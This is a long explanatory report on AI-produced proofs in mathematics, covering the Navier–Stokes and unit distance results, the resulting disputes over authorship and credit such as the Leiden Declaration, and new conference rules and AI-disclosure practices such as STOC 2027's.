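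M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, was "completely dissatisfied" with the declaration, although he shares its view of mathematics. He thought it naive to complain that corporations have commercial goals, especially as Tao had spent years encouraging mathematicians to use AI. His main objection is that universities rewarded output long before AI arrived. They judge postdocs by their publication lists and count papers and citations. He writes that it would be strange to build such a system and then blame machines for being so good at it. He thinks 25 Fields medallists missed a chance to press for different rewards.

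Doğan also asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but not at understanding them. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* describes a relevant test proposed by Peter Sarnak of Princeton. A machine with no outside data or theory would be given a conjecture that Ramanujan made about a sequence of whole numbers and asked whether it is true. The known proof relies on large bodies of theory, and Sarnak expects a machine to fail because it would have to invent something like them. This is a good test of theory-building, but a very harsh one. Pierre Deligne, one of the 25 signatories, proved the conjecture in the 1970s using decades of other people's theory, and no human would pass the test alone either.

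### How well the argument holds up

The medallists' account of what problems are for fits Navier–Stokes well. The answer has almost no practical use, so most of its value has to come from what people learn from the proof or from the satisfaction of settling the question. Gowers shows that the account leaves out some of the reasons people do mathematics. Even so, someone who mainly wants to solve problems loses more when a machine solves them first than someone who mainly wants to understand the solutions.

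So far there is less support for the claim that fast solving destroys fertile ground. Constantin and colleagues had a new theorem about OpenAI's vortex within the month. Zhang, at the University of California, Riverside, posted another in November, ruling out a class of singular flows that closely resembled OpenAI's. He had not finished reading OpenAI's paper, so he did not know whether his theorem contradicted it. Xiao Ren of Fudan University asked him to check one condition, which OpenAI's ripples turned out to violate. Zhang then proved a version without that condition and was still checking whether it applied. Because Lean has verified OpenAI's proof, a correct theorem of this kind cannot contradict it, but can usefully show which of the theorem's conditions the vortex fails to meet.

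This is much like the slow discussion the medallists said they wanted to protect. But Navier–Stokes is one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and many experts were ready to work on any solution. Few people will do the same for an obscure conjecture, and some may leave the field, as people left foliations in Thurston's day. Two months is also far too short to tell whether students will still choose to study fluids.

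The complaint about haste is the best supported. It applies to OpenAI's references and to Buckmaster's "AI slop", which he and Alpöge released early because of the competition. With more time, they and Matei Coiculescu wrote, with heavy AI assistance, what Tao calls a human-readable proof that the Euler equations break down without any force. They had finished it by 20 November. The damage seems to come mainly from the race to announce, which the companies could slow down.

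For now, ideas need people to carry them on. But Claude has already helped shorten the Riemann proof, and the declaration doesn't show that models will stay bad at explaining. Doğan's criticism of the reward system is harder for the signatories to answer, because they all hold its most famous prize.

### Rewriting the proofs

Zhen Lei and Ren, both at Fudan, have gone furthest in rewriting OpenAI's proof. They first wrote a two-part explanation of it. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026), published on 27 November, then gave a complete proof that keeps two of OpenAI's main ideas and replaces much of the rest.

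Their biggest change is to how the proof handles the errors that remain after the agents add the ripples. OpenAI's proof removes these errors in cycles, each of which corrects the flow and leaves a smaller error for the next, so it has to add up infinitely many corrections. Lei and Ren instead group neighbouring scales together and write down an equation that the whole correction for the group must satisfy. They show that improving any two guesses by a certain rule always brings them closer together, which guarantees that exactly one correction satisfies the equation.

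A pocket calculator shows the same principle. If you set it to radians, enter any number and keep pressing the cosine key, the display settles at about 0.739. You could describe this number as the limit of infinitely many key presses, but it is simpler to call it the solution of cos x = x. That description also makes it easier to ask what would happen with a different function.

Lei and Ren made their result easier to reuse in a similar way. OpenAI had proved for the flow it constructed that the remaining force fades near the singularity. Lei and Ren give one estimate that covers a family of flows, and say which properties of the flow it depends on. They also chose a different outer flow, which made three stages of the original construction unnecessary.

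Some of their additions have nothing to do with the logic. Their paper has 93 references instead of 16, including the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Other readers found OpenAI's text hard to use even where it was correct. Zhang wanted to know how fast the later corrections could grow. The text limits their growth by an exponent called K₀, but he could not find an explicit expression for K₀ and had to infer from the purpose of the corrections that it was probably small enough. A person trying to connect the proof to another theorem needs a remark about the size of K₀, though Lean can accept the proof without one.

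This resembles maintaining software. Programmers who take over working code that nobody understands also simplify it, document it, separate the reusable parts and record where those parts came from. Like the maintainers who rejected AI solutions that had passed every test, they rarely complain that the code doesn't work.

A programmer who reorganises code can rerun the old tests, however, because the program should still do the same thing. Lei and Ren changed the argument itself. OpenAI's 616,000 lines of Lean verify OpenAI's construction, so they cannot confirm that their simpler one is right. Either experts have to read the new proof or someone has to formalise it too.

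Software companies also have a reason to pay for maintenance, since customers complain when a program breaks. A verified theorem never breaks, and nobody loses money if its proof stays unreadable, so maintaining proofs depends on people who want to do it. OpenAI's release of 6 October alone gave them 372 groups of papers to work on. On 24 October Tao announced a public repository where mathematicians can share the work of revising these papers, as open-source programmers do with code. If each group took one mathematician a month, the whole set would take 31 years of work. Lei and Ren needed nearly three months for Navier–Stokes, but it is much harder than most.

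## The unit distance paper and the Leiden Declaration: who gets credit

Lei and Ren signed their simplified Navier–Stokes proof, as mathematicians normally do. It is harder to say who should sign a proof that a model found. Mathematicians began arguing about this in May 2026, when OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a famous conjecture of Erdős. OpenAI published the proof with "OpenAI" as the only author.

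### Counting unit distances

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2n. A grid can have even more pairs at a longer distance. In a 5 × 5 grid, 40 pairs are at distance 1, while 48 are a chess knight's move apart, at distance √5. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √5 puts those 48 pairs exactly one unit apart.

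| Grid | Points | Pairs at distance 1 | Pairs at distance √5 | Pairs at distance √65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 9 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 × 5 | 25 | 40 | 48 | 0 |
| 100 × 100 | 10,000 | 19,800 | 38,808 | 72,144 |

Because 5 = 1² + 2², a grid point can have eight others at distance √5. The number 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point can have 16 others at distance √65. Multiplying by another suitable prime doubles the count again (5 × 13 × 17 gives 32), but the distance gets longer and the grid has to be much bigger. So the number of pairs per point grows without limit as the grid grows, but extremely slowly.

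Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, the largest possible number of pairs is below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. He later offered $500 for a proof or disproof. The best upper bound, proved in 1984, was of order n^(4/3).

According to OpenAI (2026), the model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many values of n. The original proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton soon showed that δ = 0.014 works. For 10,000 points, n^0.014 is only about 1.14 pairs per point, compared with 7.2 for the grid at distance √65. The new arrangements beat the grid only when n is enormous, because their exponent stays at 1.014 while the grid's falls towards 1.

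### How the model beat the grid

The point (a, b) corresponds to the complex number a + bi. The number 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing 2 + i by 2 − i gives (3 + 4i)/5. This number has length 1 because 3² + 4² = 5², so adding it to any point moves that point by one unit. Factorizations like this one therefore give steps of length 1. A set of points has many unit distances if many of these steps lead from one point in the set to another.

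Erdős's grid amounts to staying in this number system and using more and more primes. The model used a fixed set of primes and moved to larger and larger number systems, in which one prime can split into many factors. Suppose that the factors form f mirror-image pairs, like 2 + i and 2 − i. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^f products, and comparing these products gives at least

2^f / h

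different numbers of length 1. Here h is the class number, which measures how badly unique factorization fails in the system. With 20 pairs, 2^f is already more than a million.

But h may grow just as fast, or the points of a larger system may be too spread out. In the 1960s Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich found infinite sequences of number systems in which both effects are limited. Even there, h can grow by a fixed factor with each extra pair, so the model used several primes at once to outpace that growth. After reading the proof, Sawin noticed that high powers of a single prime would work instead, which simplified the argument.

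### Where the proof came from

The model produced the argument in one attempt, and people then improved the text with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. AI also wrote the prompt, which left open whether the conjecture was true or false. In Computational Complexity's *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch named the OpenAI researchers Lijie Chen, who used the model to get the proof, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, who checked it.

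Nine outside mathematicians then wrote a companion paper with a shorter proof, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They trace the proof's crucial ideas to three older sources: the work of Golod and Shafarevich, a counting argument associated with Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, and a method for controlling how primes split, by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna. The model's reasoning suggests that it used the last of these directly.

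Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, complained that OpenAI's paper did not properly cite closely related work. Readers assume that a person who leaves out such work didn't know it and had the ideas independently, but they can't assume this of a model that has, in some sense, read everything.

The nine disagreed somewhat about how original the proof was. Arul Shankar thought it showed that models can have ingenious ideas of their own. Wood believed that a group of suitable experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent as long looking for it as they spent reading the model's solution. But she added that nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group. Bloom said that one person would have needed time for the problem, a serious wish to disprove a conjecture that Erdős firmly believed, faith in unfamiliar number systems, and enough class field theory to make them work.

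Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number systems. He had considered letting them grow, but found the idea "very scary" because such attempts take a lot of time and often fail. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new that nobody saw coming.

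A human author would have lost little credit for any of this. Mathematicians admire people who apply a known tool in a field where nobody expected it to work, and Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation.

### OpenAI as the author

In a comment on the post, Bubeck objected to Gasarch naming the three researchers. He wrote that the result was an achievement of the whole company, because so much work goes into creating a model that can do this, and he called it "simply inappropriate" to single out the people "at the end of the funnel". Gasarch, who had just suggested that perhaps all three should have been authors, deferred to him.

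Other commenters did not. One asked for the names of everyone involved, for the sake of transparency. Another pointed out that many papers have long author lists and that OpenAI could have named everyone, and suspected the company of marketing itself before going public. The only evidence for that motive is that the company's name got most of the attention.

Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Gasarch, sided with Bubeck, with conditions, in *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026). He thought that if OpenAI submitted the paper to a journal, the company should list everyone who had worked on the model and name someone to handle correspondence. He would not list as authors the mathematicians whose papers the model was trained on, because mathematicians cite the work they rely on rather than adding its authors to their own papers.

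Fortnow also thought that OpenAI's claim should end once it released the model. The model would then be a tool, and an outsider who used it to solve a problem, even with a single prompt, would not have to name its makers as co-authors. This rule is sensible, but it undermines Bubeck's argument, because building a model takes the same amount of work whether or not the public can use it. If that work earns authorship, OpenAI's staff should be co-authors of every paper that relies on ChatGPT, which hardly anyone would accept.

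A better argument for listing the company as author is that the three researchers did not have the ideas either. Naming only them would have suggested that they had solved an 80-year-old problem. But OpenAI could have avoided this by signing as a company and saying, in a sentence or two, what each researcher did.

### Claude as the author, and people as authors

Anthropic soon announced its own disproof of the conjecture, with a weaker bound than Sawin's. A commenter on Fortnow's post noted that this disproof had "Claude" as an author.

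Four physicists had already tried a compromise in February 2026, when they published a paper with Kevin Weil of OpenAI as a fifth author. Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, in *What does generative AI mean for science?*, describe him as signing "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, which the physicists had used extensively. This gives the model a place on the author line and a person who can answer for it, although it is odd for an executive to represent a chatbot's share of the thinking.

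Most academics publish under their own names and explain what the AI did. The clearest example so far is a paper on minimum spanning trees. Given the cost of each possible road between a group of towns, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of roads that connects them all. In *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026) gave a method whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Earlier methods either made random choices or were very slightly slower, and whether a method could avoid both had been an open question for decades.

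Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three researchers' account of who did what. They say the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's 6.2 Astra), "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they then verified the proof and worked to simplify and clarify it. Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on the same problem.

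People cannot always be so definite. Vakil was unsure whose idea was whose in a paper that he and his colleagues had produced with FullProof, a Google DeepMind system for finding proofs. When a mathematician and a model exchange suggestions for days, a good idea may begin as a vague hint from one, become precise in a reply from the other, and work only after a correction. Rajagopal's question about imitating his geometric series was such a hint, and it set ChatGPT on the way to its best idea. Human co-authors have the same difficulty, and they can avoid settling it by signing in alphabetical order, but this doesn't help when one of the contributors cannot sign.

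### The publishers' rule

Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals. COPE says an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work and, having no legal standing, cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. An author line rewards people, shows who is responsible and records where the work came from, and the rule serves some of these purposes much better than others.

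The rule works best for assigning responsibility. Somebody has to answer readers' questions and correct mistakes, and people can do both. So can a company, up to a point, as OpenAI did when it withdrew or repaired some of its October proofs. A company can also hold copyright and declare a conflict of interest (a large one in this case), so COPE's reasons do not exclude "OpenAI" the way they exclude "Claude". Lean reduces the need for anyone to vouch for a proof's correctness, but it cannot check whether the introduction credits the right people.

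The rule is about half right as a way of handing out rewards. Claude has no career to benefit from authorship, so listing it as an author mainly advertises Anthropic. But the rule also lets people be rewarded for ideas they did not have. On a list of publications, five theorems that Astra found look the same as five that the applicant found. Khanna, Putterman and Song were candid about this, which is easier for people who already have a reputation.

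Credit for being first has also become rather arbitrary. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in the 1970s, and OpenAI released another later the same day. The conjecture holds that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of an n × n grid of numbers grows faster than any fixed power of n. Aaronson's first impression was that the two proofs used similar techniques, though Anthropic's gave the stronger bound. Under the traditional rule, Anthropic gets the credit because it released its proof some hours earlier, but that lead is little evidence of which company contributed more.

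The rule works worst as a record of where ideas came from. It requires the paper to list only Khanna, Putterman and Song as authors, though by their own account its main ideas were not theirs. They correct this in a statement in the paper, but citation counts and publication lists use only the author line.

Fortnow separates the purposes with a thought experiment. Suppose you write a paper with a student by email, each doing half the work, and then discover that the student was mostly pasting your emails into ChatGPT and sending back the replies. The student should come off the paper, because he contributed almost nothing. But Fortnow would still find it strange for you to be the sole author, because half the ideas were not yours, even though you can take full responsibility for the paper.

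A careful statement of how a result was found can give much more detail about its origins than an author line. *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026), a single-author paper, studies how to split a network in two by removing the set of links with the smallest total weight, and how to prove that no set has a smaller total. Before using AI, the author had proved a bound for networks in which every two points have a link. Given that proof, GPT-6 Astra produced the same bound for all networks. Another of the paper's methods began in a conversation with Paweł Gawrychowski, who mentioned that part of his earlier joint work would apply. The author asked Astra to try to develop this into a full algorithm, and Astra quickly wrote up the part that applied and identified the main remaining obstacle.

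*Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), another November paper, says only that its authors developed the ideas "through discussions with" the same model. This may be all they could honestly say, if their experience was like Vakil's. But a hiring committee can't tell from it whether the authors led those discussions or followed them.

### Credit in software and in physics

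Programmers already record credit and responsibility separately. Git, which most of them use to track changes, stores who wrote each change (the author) and who added it to the project (the committer). Contributors to the Linux operating system also add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code. Under the project's rules for AI tools, only a person may sign off, and contributors name the model in an "Assisted-by" line.

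Mathematicians could copy this fairly easily. A paper could have one line for the people responsible for it and another for the people and models that supplied the main ideas, and databases could store both. Deciding what counts as a main idea is harder. Nothing records who first thought of letting the number systems grow in the way that Git can record who changed a line of code.

Credit also matters less in software. Programmers mostly earn a salary for their code, their employers usually own it, and few users know or care who wrote it. An engineer who lets an agent write a feature has still done the job, but a young mathematician who lets a model prove a theorem loses one of her few chances to show what she can do.

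Particle physics offers a precedent for crediting very large groups. Fortnow compares OpenAI's paper with the one in which the ATLAS team reported the Higgs boson. The ATLAS paper's author line reads "ATLAS Collaboration", and the names of nearly 3,000 people follow at the end. They include people who built and ran the detector, so the physicists accept Bubeck's principle that those who make an instrument deserve credit for discoveries made with it, but they also print the names. The list doesn't show who had which idea, so physicists who want to hire someone on it have to ask colleagues.

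The comparison with ATLAS fails once outsiders can use the model. The collaboration that built the ATLAS detector is the one that uses it, whereas anyone with a subscription can use a released model. Such a model is more like a commercial microscope, whose maker gets a mention in the methods section.

### The Leiden Declaration

On 2 June 2026, thirteen days after OpenAI's announcement, a group of mathematicians published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. It began as a community initiative, and the International Mathematical Union, which awards the Fields Medal, endorsed it. By 19 June it had 2,616 signatories.

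The drafters start from five things they value in mathematics:

- Proofs give the highest degree of certainty, and they also explain why a result is true.
- Results have specific authors, who take the credit and are responsible for correctness.
- Anyone can in principle check an argument, without secret knowledge or privately owned equipment.
- Mathematicians judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance.
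- Research gives communities of mathematicians understanding and judgement, and they choose its direction themselves.

They argue that AI threatens all five, and that students and early-career mathematicians often suffer most. Models produce plausible arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs, and a formal proof can also mislead if its formal statement does not match the human one. Referees, already under pressure, may be unable to keep up.

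AI also threatens attribution, because models trained on published papers often return results without properly citing the people whose work they combine. The drafters add that companies obtained much of this training material by exploiting licences written without AI in mind, or by violating copyright. Victor Wang, one of the nine who wrote the companion paper, had earlier doubted that Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna expected an AI system to turn their work into headline results with large financial consequences. He asked whether mathematicians who post papers freely mean them to be free for AI to use too.

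The Declaration makes recommendations for individuals, institutions, governments and industry. It lets individual mathematicians choose whether and how to use AI, but holds them responsible for keeping the discipline healthy. It takes a firm position on credit, affirming "the humanity of authorship".

The unit distance paper breaks some of these principles and satisfies others. It has no specific human author, and Wood found its citations inadequate. But the simplified proof is a few pages long, and anyone who has taken a graduate course in algebraic number theory can check it without access to OpenAI's model. The drafters ask that people be able to understand an argument without privately owned equipment, but not that they be able to discover it without such equipment.

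### Objections to the Declaration

Several mathematicians refused to sign because they thought an AI system that generates a valid proof should, in some circumstances, count as its author. The number theorist Michael Harris answered them in *Quick clarification on authorship*, a post in his newsletter, Silicon Reckoner. He defends human authorship as a political position, without claiming that it follows from the meaning of the word "author". He explains in the newsletter that he means "political" in Aristotle's sense, in which politics aims at justice and the common advantage. He regards the technology industry's vision of mathematics without mathematicians as equally political.

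This is a stronger defence than an argument about whether Claude really has ideas, because it still holds if models improve. But it also means people should judge the rule by its effects. Reserving the author line for humans may well protect careers and keep somebody responsible. That is no reason for papers to be vague about which ideas came from a model, and a rule that encouraged vagueness would harm the honest record the drafters want.

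Geordie Williamson thinks that human-only authorship is already unrealistic. After the minimum spanning tree paper, it is hard to dispute that some mathematical ideas come from AI. A rule that only humans may sign papers is still quite workable, though, because journals can refuse papers signed by Claude. They have much less power over AI companies, which can publish on their own websites and get more attention there than in most journals.

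Bachman, another critic, argues that humans will get less and less credit if people cite only the direct sources of a result. Suppose a model proves a theorem in 2026 using a lemma that someone published in 2014, and cites the lemma. A 2028 paper uses only the model's theorem, so it cites only the model. Old results have always dropped out of reference lists this way, but the credit used to go to other people. Citing every earlier result that a theorem depends on would be impractical, and mathematicians never did so before AI. But they could make a habit of citing the human source of an idea alongside the AI paper that used it.

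In July, Gowers doubted that there is one proper way to evaluate mathematics, which weakens the Declaration's appeal to shared standards. He is also sceptical that there are roles only humans can fill. That is a problem for anyone who defends human authorship by pointing to what machines cannot do, though not for Harris.

### Other ways to share out credit

In *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), which also discusses credit for AI contributions, András Juhász of Oxford admits that he too fears for mathematicians' jobs. But he thinks many recent statements confuse this fear with the purpose of research, which he sees as enlarging public knowledge and understanding of mathematics, whether the discoveries are made by people, AI or both together. He would preserve people's ability to explore the subject, but he would not keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

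If Juhász is right about the aim, an accurate record of AI's contribution matters for practical reasons that don't depend on honouring the model. If readers know that a model supplied an idea, they also know that there may be nobody who can explain it, and that other researchers can probably get similar ideas from the same model.

*Evaluating mathematical merit*, by Guo (2026) of Renmin University in Beijing, proposes a strict rule for credit. People would get none for any part of a paper that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if they did it by hand. They would get credit only for what remains, which might be the choice of problem, a decisive observation, a new concept or the organisation of a theory. Under this rule Khanna, Putterman and Song would get little credit for the main ideas of their algorithm, which seems fair and is close to what they say themselves.

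But the amount left over would shrink with every new model. A proof might deserve full credit in January and none by December, and a doctoral student could not know what would count by graduation. Guo's test is also hard to carry out. Once a proof is public, a model may reproduce it from the published text, and before then somebody would have to run the model many times to show that it could not find the proof. Applying the test as of the day the work began would be easier, but a committee would still have to guess what the tools of the time could do.

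In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect the "ownership culture" of priority and publication records to decline. They want universities to stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability and to rely more on talks, discussions, oral examinations, mentoring and collaborative work. A candidate who has to answer questions for an hour cannot easily pass off a model's understanding as her own. But questioning candidates takes far longer than reading a list of publications, and it favours people who think quickly in front of an audience, and many good mathematicians do not.

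## The STOC 2027 rules and AI statements in papers: how publication is changing

A long publication list is also weaker evidence of ability than it used to be, because papers now take so little effort to write. ChatGPT took under two hours to find and write up its result on sumsets. An expert may still need days or weeks to check a paper like that, and journals and conferences mostly rely on unpaid experts to do it.

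### More papers than referees can read

In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026), a doctoral student at Cornell, reports that the number of papers posted on arXiv each month in the most affected fields of mathematics, such as combinatorics, has almost doubled since 2025. The number has also clearly risen in algebraic geometry, where models had been less useful. Harlev doesn't know how many of the extra papers are junk and how many come from people solving problems faster. He thinks the mix hardly matters for journals, which cannot cope with either.

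Better figures exist for theoretical computer science, where researchers prove theorems about algorithms and computation. Its conferences fill much of the role that journals have in the rest of mathematics, with committees that read and select full papers. *Explaining the New Policies*, from the ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), gives figures for several conferences. The 2027 total for STOC comes from its public list of submissions in early November.

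| Conference | Subject | Submissions for 2027 compared with 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| STOC | Theoretical computer science | 1,665, up from about 800 |
| SODA | Algorithms | 50% more |
| ITCS | Theoretical computer science | 66% more |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 60,000, up from 20,000 |

STOC's committee has 99 members. If every paper needs three reviews, each member is responsible for about 24 reviews with 800 papers and about 50 with 1,665. Members can pass papers to outside reviewers, but they also review for the other conferences.

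*On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) describes what this was like at SODA. Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had 42 papers to assess, and at least 12 were poor papers that relied heavily on AI. He could dismiss half of those at a glance. The others were harder to spot, and one got good scores from experts who had read only its polished opening pages. SODA's reviewers don't have to read past the tenth page, and the proofs after that had no substance. The people who submitted another paper admitted that they had never read it. They wanted to find out whether a model could get a paper past human referees, and they planned to train the model on the referees' comments.

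Careful researchers are under pressure too. Harlev describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Mathematicians get credit for being first, so their best strategy is to solve problems with AI as fast as possible and write each one up just well enough to publish. Harlev used AI to solve a significant open problem in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. He then spent three weeks with his adviser looking for the idea that made the proof natural, and partway through he started to worry that someone else would publish first.

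Fraud could become easier too. Paper mills write fake research papers and sell them to scientists, and by one estimate they account for at least 2 per cent of submissions across the sciences. Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *A new type of paper mill*, warns that a mill could use one program to pick out important mathematical questions and others to try to answer them, then sell papers containing the successful answers. He doesn't claim that anyone has done this. Such papers would be hard to catch because the theorems might be correct, even though the people named as authors hadn't done the work.

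### The five STOC rules

Besides volume, the STOC committee worried about the mediocre papers it expected from people who did not know the field's standards, and about talks by authors who could not answer basic questions about their own results. After long discussions it voted for five changes, which it calls experiments. Lance Fortnow went through an earlier version in *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity.

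No author may appear on more than five submissions. The committee hoped this would keep the total low enough for proper discussion of each paper. But ten people who each write alone can still submit 50 papers, and a group can divide its papers among its members. Fortnow worries about students whose adviser is already on too many papers. The 1,665 submissions slightly exceeded the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had thought reasonable to expect, though there might have been more without the limit.

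CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, allows 25 papers per author, but only one of them may come from a team in which nobody is qualified to review. People who want to submit many papers therefore have to include potential reviewers on their teams. The rule is harsh on newcomers, but unlike STOC's limit, it ties the number of papers to the supply of people who can review them.

STOC also requires authors to put their names on submissions, which had been anonymous since 2023, and every author must be human. The committee wants authors to stand behind their work, and knowing who they are makes conflicts of interest easier to avoid. STOC's reviewers would also be able to see who had used them for an experiment, which SODA's reviewers could not. But someone can still sign a paper without having read it, the threat of embarrassment is less of a deterrent to people with no reputation in the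 field, and reviewers may be more lenient with famous authors.

The organisers post every submission online. The committee expects this to discourage authors from sending in unfinished drafts, and posting also lets reviewers give a paper to a language model without breaching confidentiality. Authors could previously submit a preliminary result and extend it during review, because reviewers were not supposed to build on it. Now a rival with a good model may extend it first. Fortnow thinks some authors will hold work back, while others will use AI to add the extensions before the deadline. Models are also good at making a rough draft look finished, so the rule may improve the presentation of submissions more than their content.

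The fourth rule requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the problem and the main ideas of the proof. STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers need not watch the video but may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

Of the five rules, the video requirement tests understanding most directly. Fortnow thinks that faking a video of an author with AI would cost too much for now, and that viewers could probably tell if an author were reading an AI-written script. He also fears that reviewers will mark down non-native English speakers. A bigger weakness is that the committee wanted authors who can answer questions, and nobody can question a recording. An author could learn a 25-minute talk from a model and still be unable to defend the proof, and the co-authors don't have to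 appear. Watching every video once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each committee member. The committee expects reviewers to use the videos particularly when they suspect that the authors don't understand an AI-generated paper.

Authors and reviewers may use language models. The committee thinks models can help authors with research and writing, and help reviewers check proofs and search for earlier work, as long as the reviewers still make the judgement. Authors have to disclose any substantive use, though not light copy-editing, and reviewers have to describe theirs in the review. Either could lie about their use. For example, a reviewer could paste in a model's report, change a few phrases and say the model had only checked the references. But a ban would have been even harder to enforce, and would have penalised the people who obeyed it.

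### How many papers disclose AI

Hendrik De Bie of Ghent University wanted to know how many mathematicians were already using AI and how they reported it. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026), he checked by hand every new arXiv paper in classical analysis and representation theory from Monday 14 to Friday 18 September 2026, including papers cross-listed from other fields. He looked for an AI statement, a passage saying whether and how the authors had used AI. The sample contained 152 papers by about 300 authors.

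| What the paper stated | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 85 | 55.9% |
| The authors did not use AI | 6 | 3.9% |
| AI helped only with language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| AI helped with the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |

The two fields differed very little. De Bie also wrote to every paper's authors, asking them to add a statement or suggesting improvements to the one they had. By the time he published the results, he had received 33 replies, some of them AI-generated. Several authors promised to add a statement when they revised their papers.

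De Bie thinks 34.9 per cent is probably too low. The 85 papers with no AI statement could have been written with any amount of AI help or none, so if the other statements were accurate, the true share for that week was between 35 and 91 per cent. The sample also covered a single week, just after the Navier–Stokes announcement, and the two fields he knew best may not be typical. The share could well be higher in combinatorics, where the number of papers has risen most. With only 152 papers, chance could also put the 34.9 per cent out by seven or eight points in either direction.

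### What publishers and societies ask for

Springer told the editors of a journal on whose board De Bie serves that it would make AI statements compulsory for all new submissions by the end of 2026. Because authors could no longer omit the statement, this should give a much better count than De Bie could get, though they could still understate what a model did.

arXiv has asked authors since 2023 to report significant use of text-generating AI, in line with the standards of their field, and does not accept an AI tool as an author. But it doesn't make authors who used no AI declare it, so a reader cannot tell whether a silent paper complies. An arXiv editor who replied to De Bie promised to look further into the matter.

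The ACM, the computing society behind STOC, also allows authors to publish AI-generated text if they disclose it and take full responsibility for it. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) explains how this policy changed the rules at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. In 2026 the conference banned authors from generating text with language models and allowed them to use the models only for formatting, grammar and fluency. For 2027 it replaced the ban with a disclosure requirement.

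Mathematical societies have mostly set out principles and left the details to journals. The Leiden Declaration asks authors to disclose their use of AI carefully and asks journals to develop policies. Leslie Ann Goldberg of Oxford, one of its supporters, says in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* that the matter is urgent because inaccurate drafts are easy to produce and, once they enter the literature, other people build on their mistakes.

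*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians to make recommendations to AI companies. It restates the traditional norm that authors should understand their argument, check it themselves and take full responsibility for it. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss how research should adapt. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests that large teams might list who did what, as laboratory scientists do. Where roles aren't clearly separate, the report says the authors should between them understand the paper in detail, even if Lean or an AI has checked it.

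None of these rules limits how much of the mathematics a model may produce. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, sees a consensus emerging that journals should judge the mathematics, whoever or whatever produced it. He agrees, but points out that hiring and prize committees have long treated publication in a good journal as evidence of the author's ability. Someone else will have to assess the author's contribution if journals no longer do.

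### The argument over disclosure

SODA already had a disclosure rule, and Kretschmer found it practically useless. Its wording was vague, authors who broke the rule rarely faced a penalty, and few who followed it gave enough detail to be helpful. He wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements, and mathematicians to treat writing them as part of the research. Mathematics largely escaped the reproducibility crisis that hit psychology and medicine, because readers could check the proofs. Kretschmer thinks this protection also left mathematicians with little training in research ethics, which they now need.

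He does this himself, opening his essay by naming the model he used, GPT-5.6 Sol, and listing its uses, which included finding examples, searching for legal precedents and reminding him of forgotten words.

In *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, Bill Gasarch (2026) asks what anyone is supposed to do with AI disclosures. He imagines four papers. AI only tidied the prose in the first, shortened the proofs in the second, answered the author's questions in the third, and both supplied and answered the questions in the fourth. As he understands it, STOC will not hold any of these uses against the author, which is sensible because it removes the reason to lie. But authors are already responsible for errors and referees should already be looking for them, so he asks how, if at all, disclosure should change the way a referee reads a paper.

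Detailed AI statements can help referees check proofs. First Proof's referees found that AI systems often proved easy steps at length and skipped over the hardest ones. A referee who knows that a model wrote the proof of Lemma 4 can look for skipped steps there, but wouldn't know to do so from the sentence "AI was used in this work". De Bie recommends that authors name the models, the sections or theorems the models contributed to, and whether they were used to explore, prove or review.

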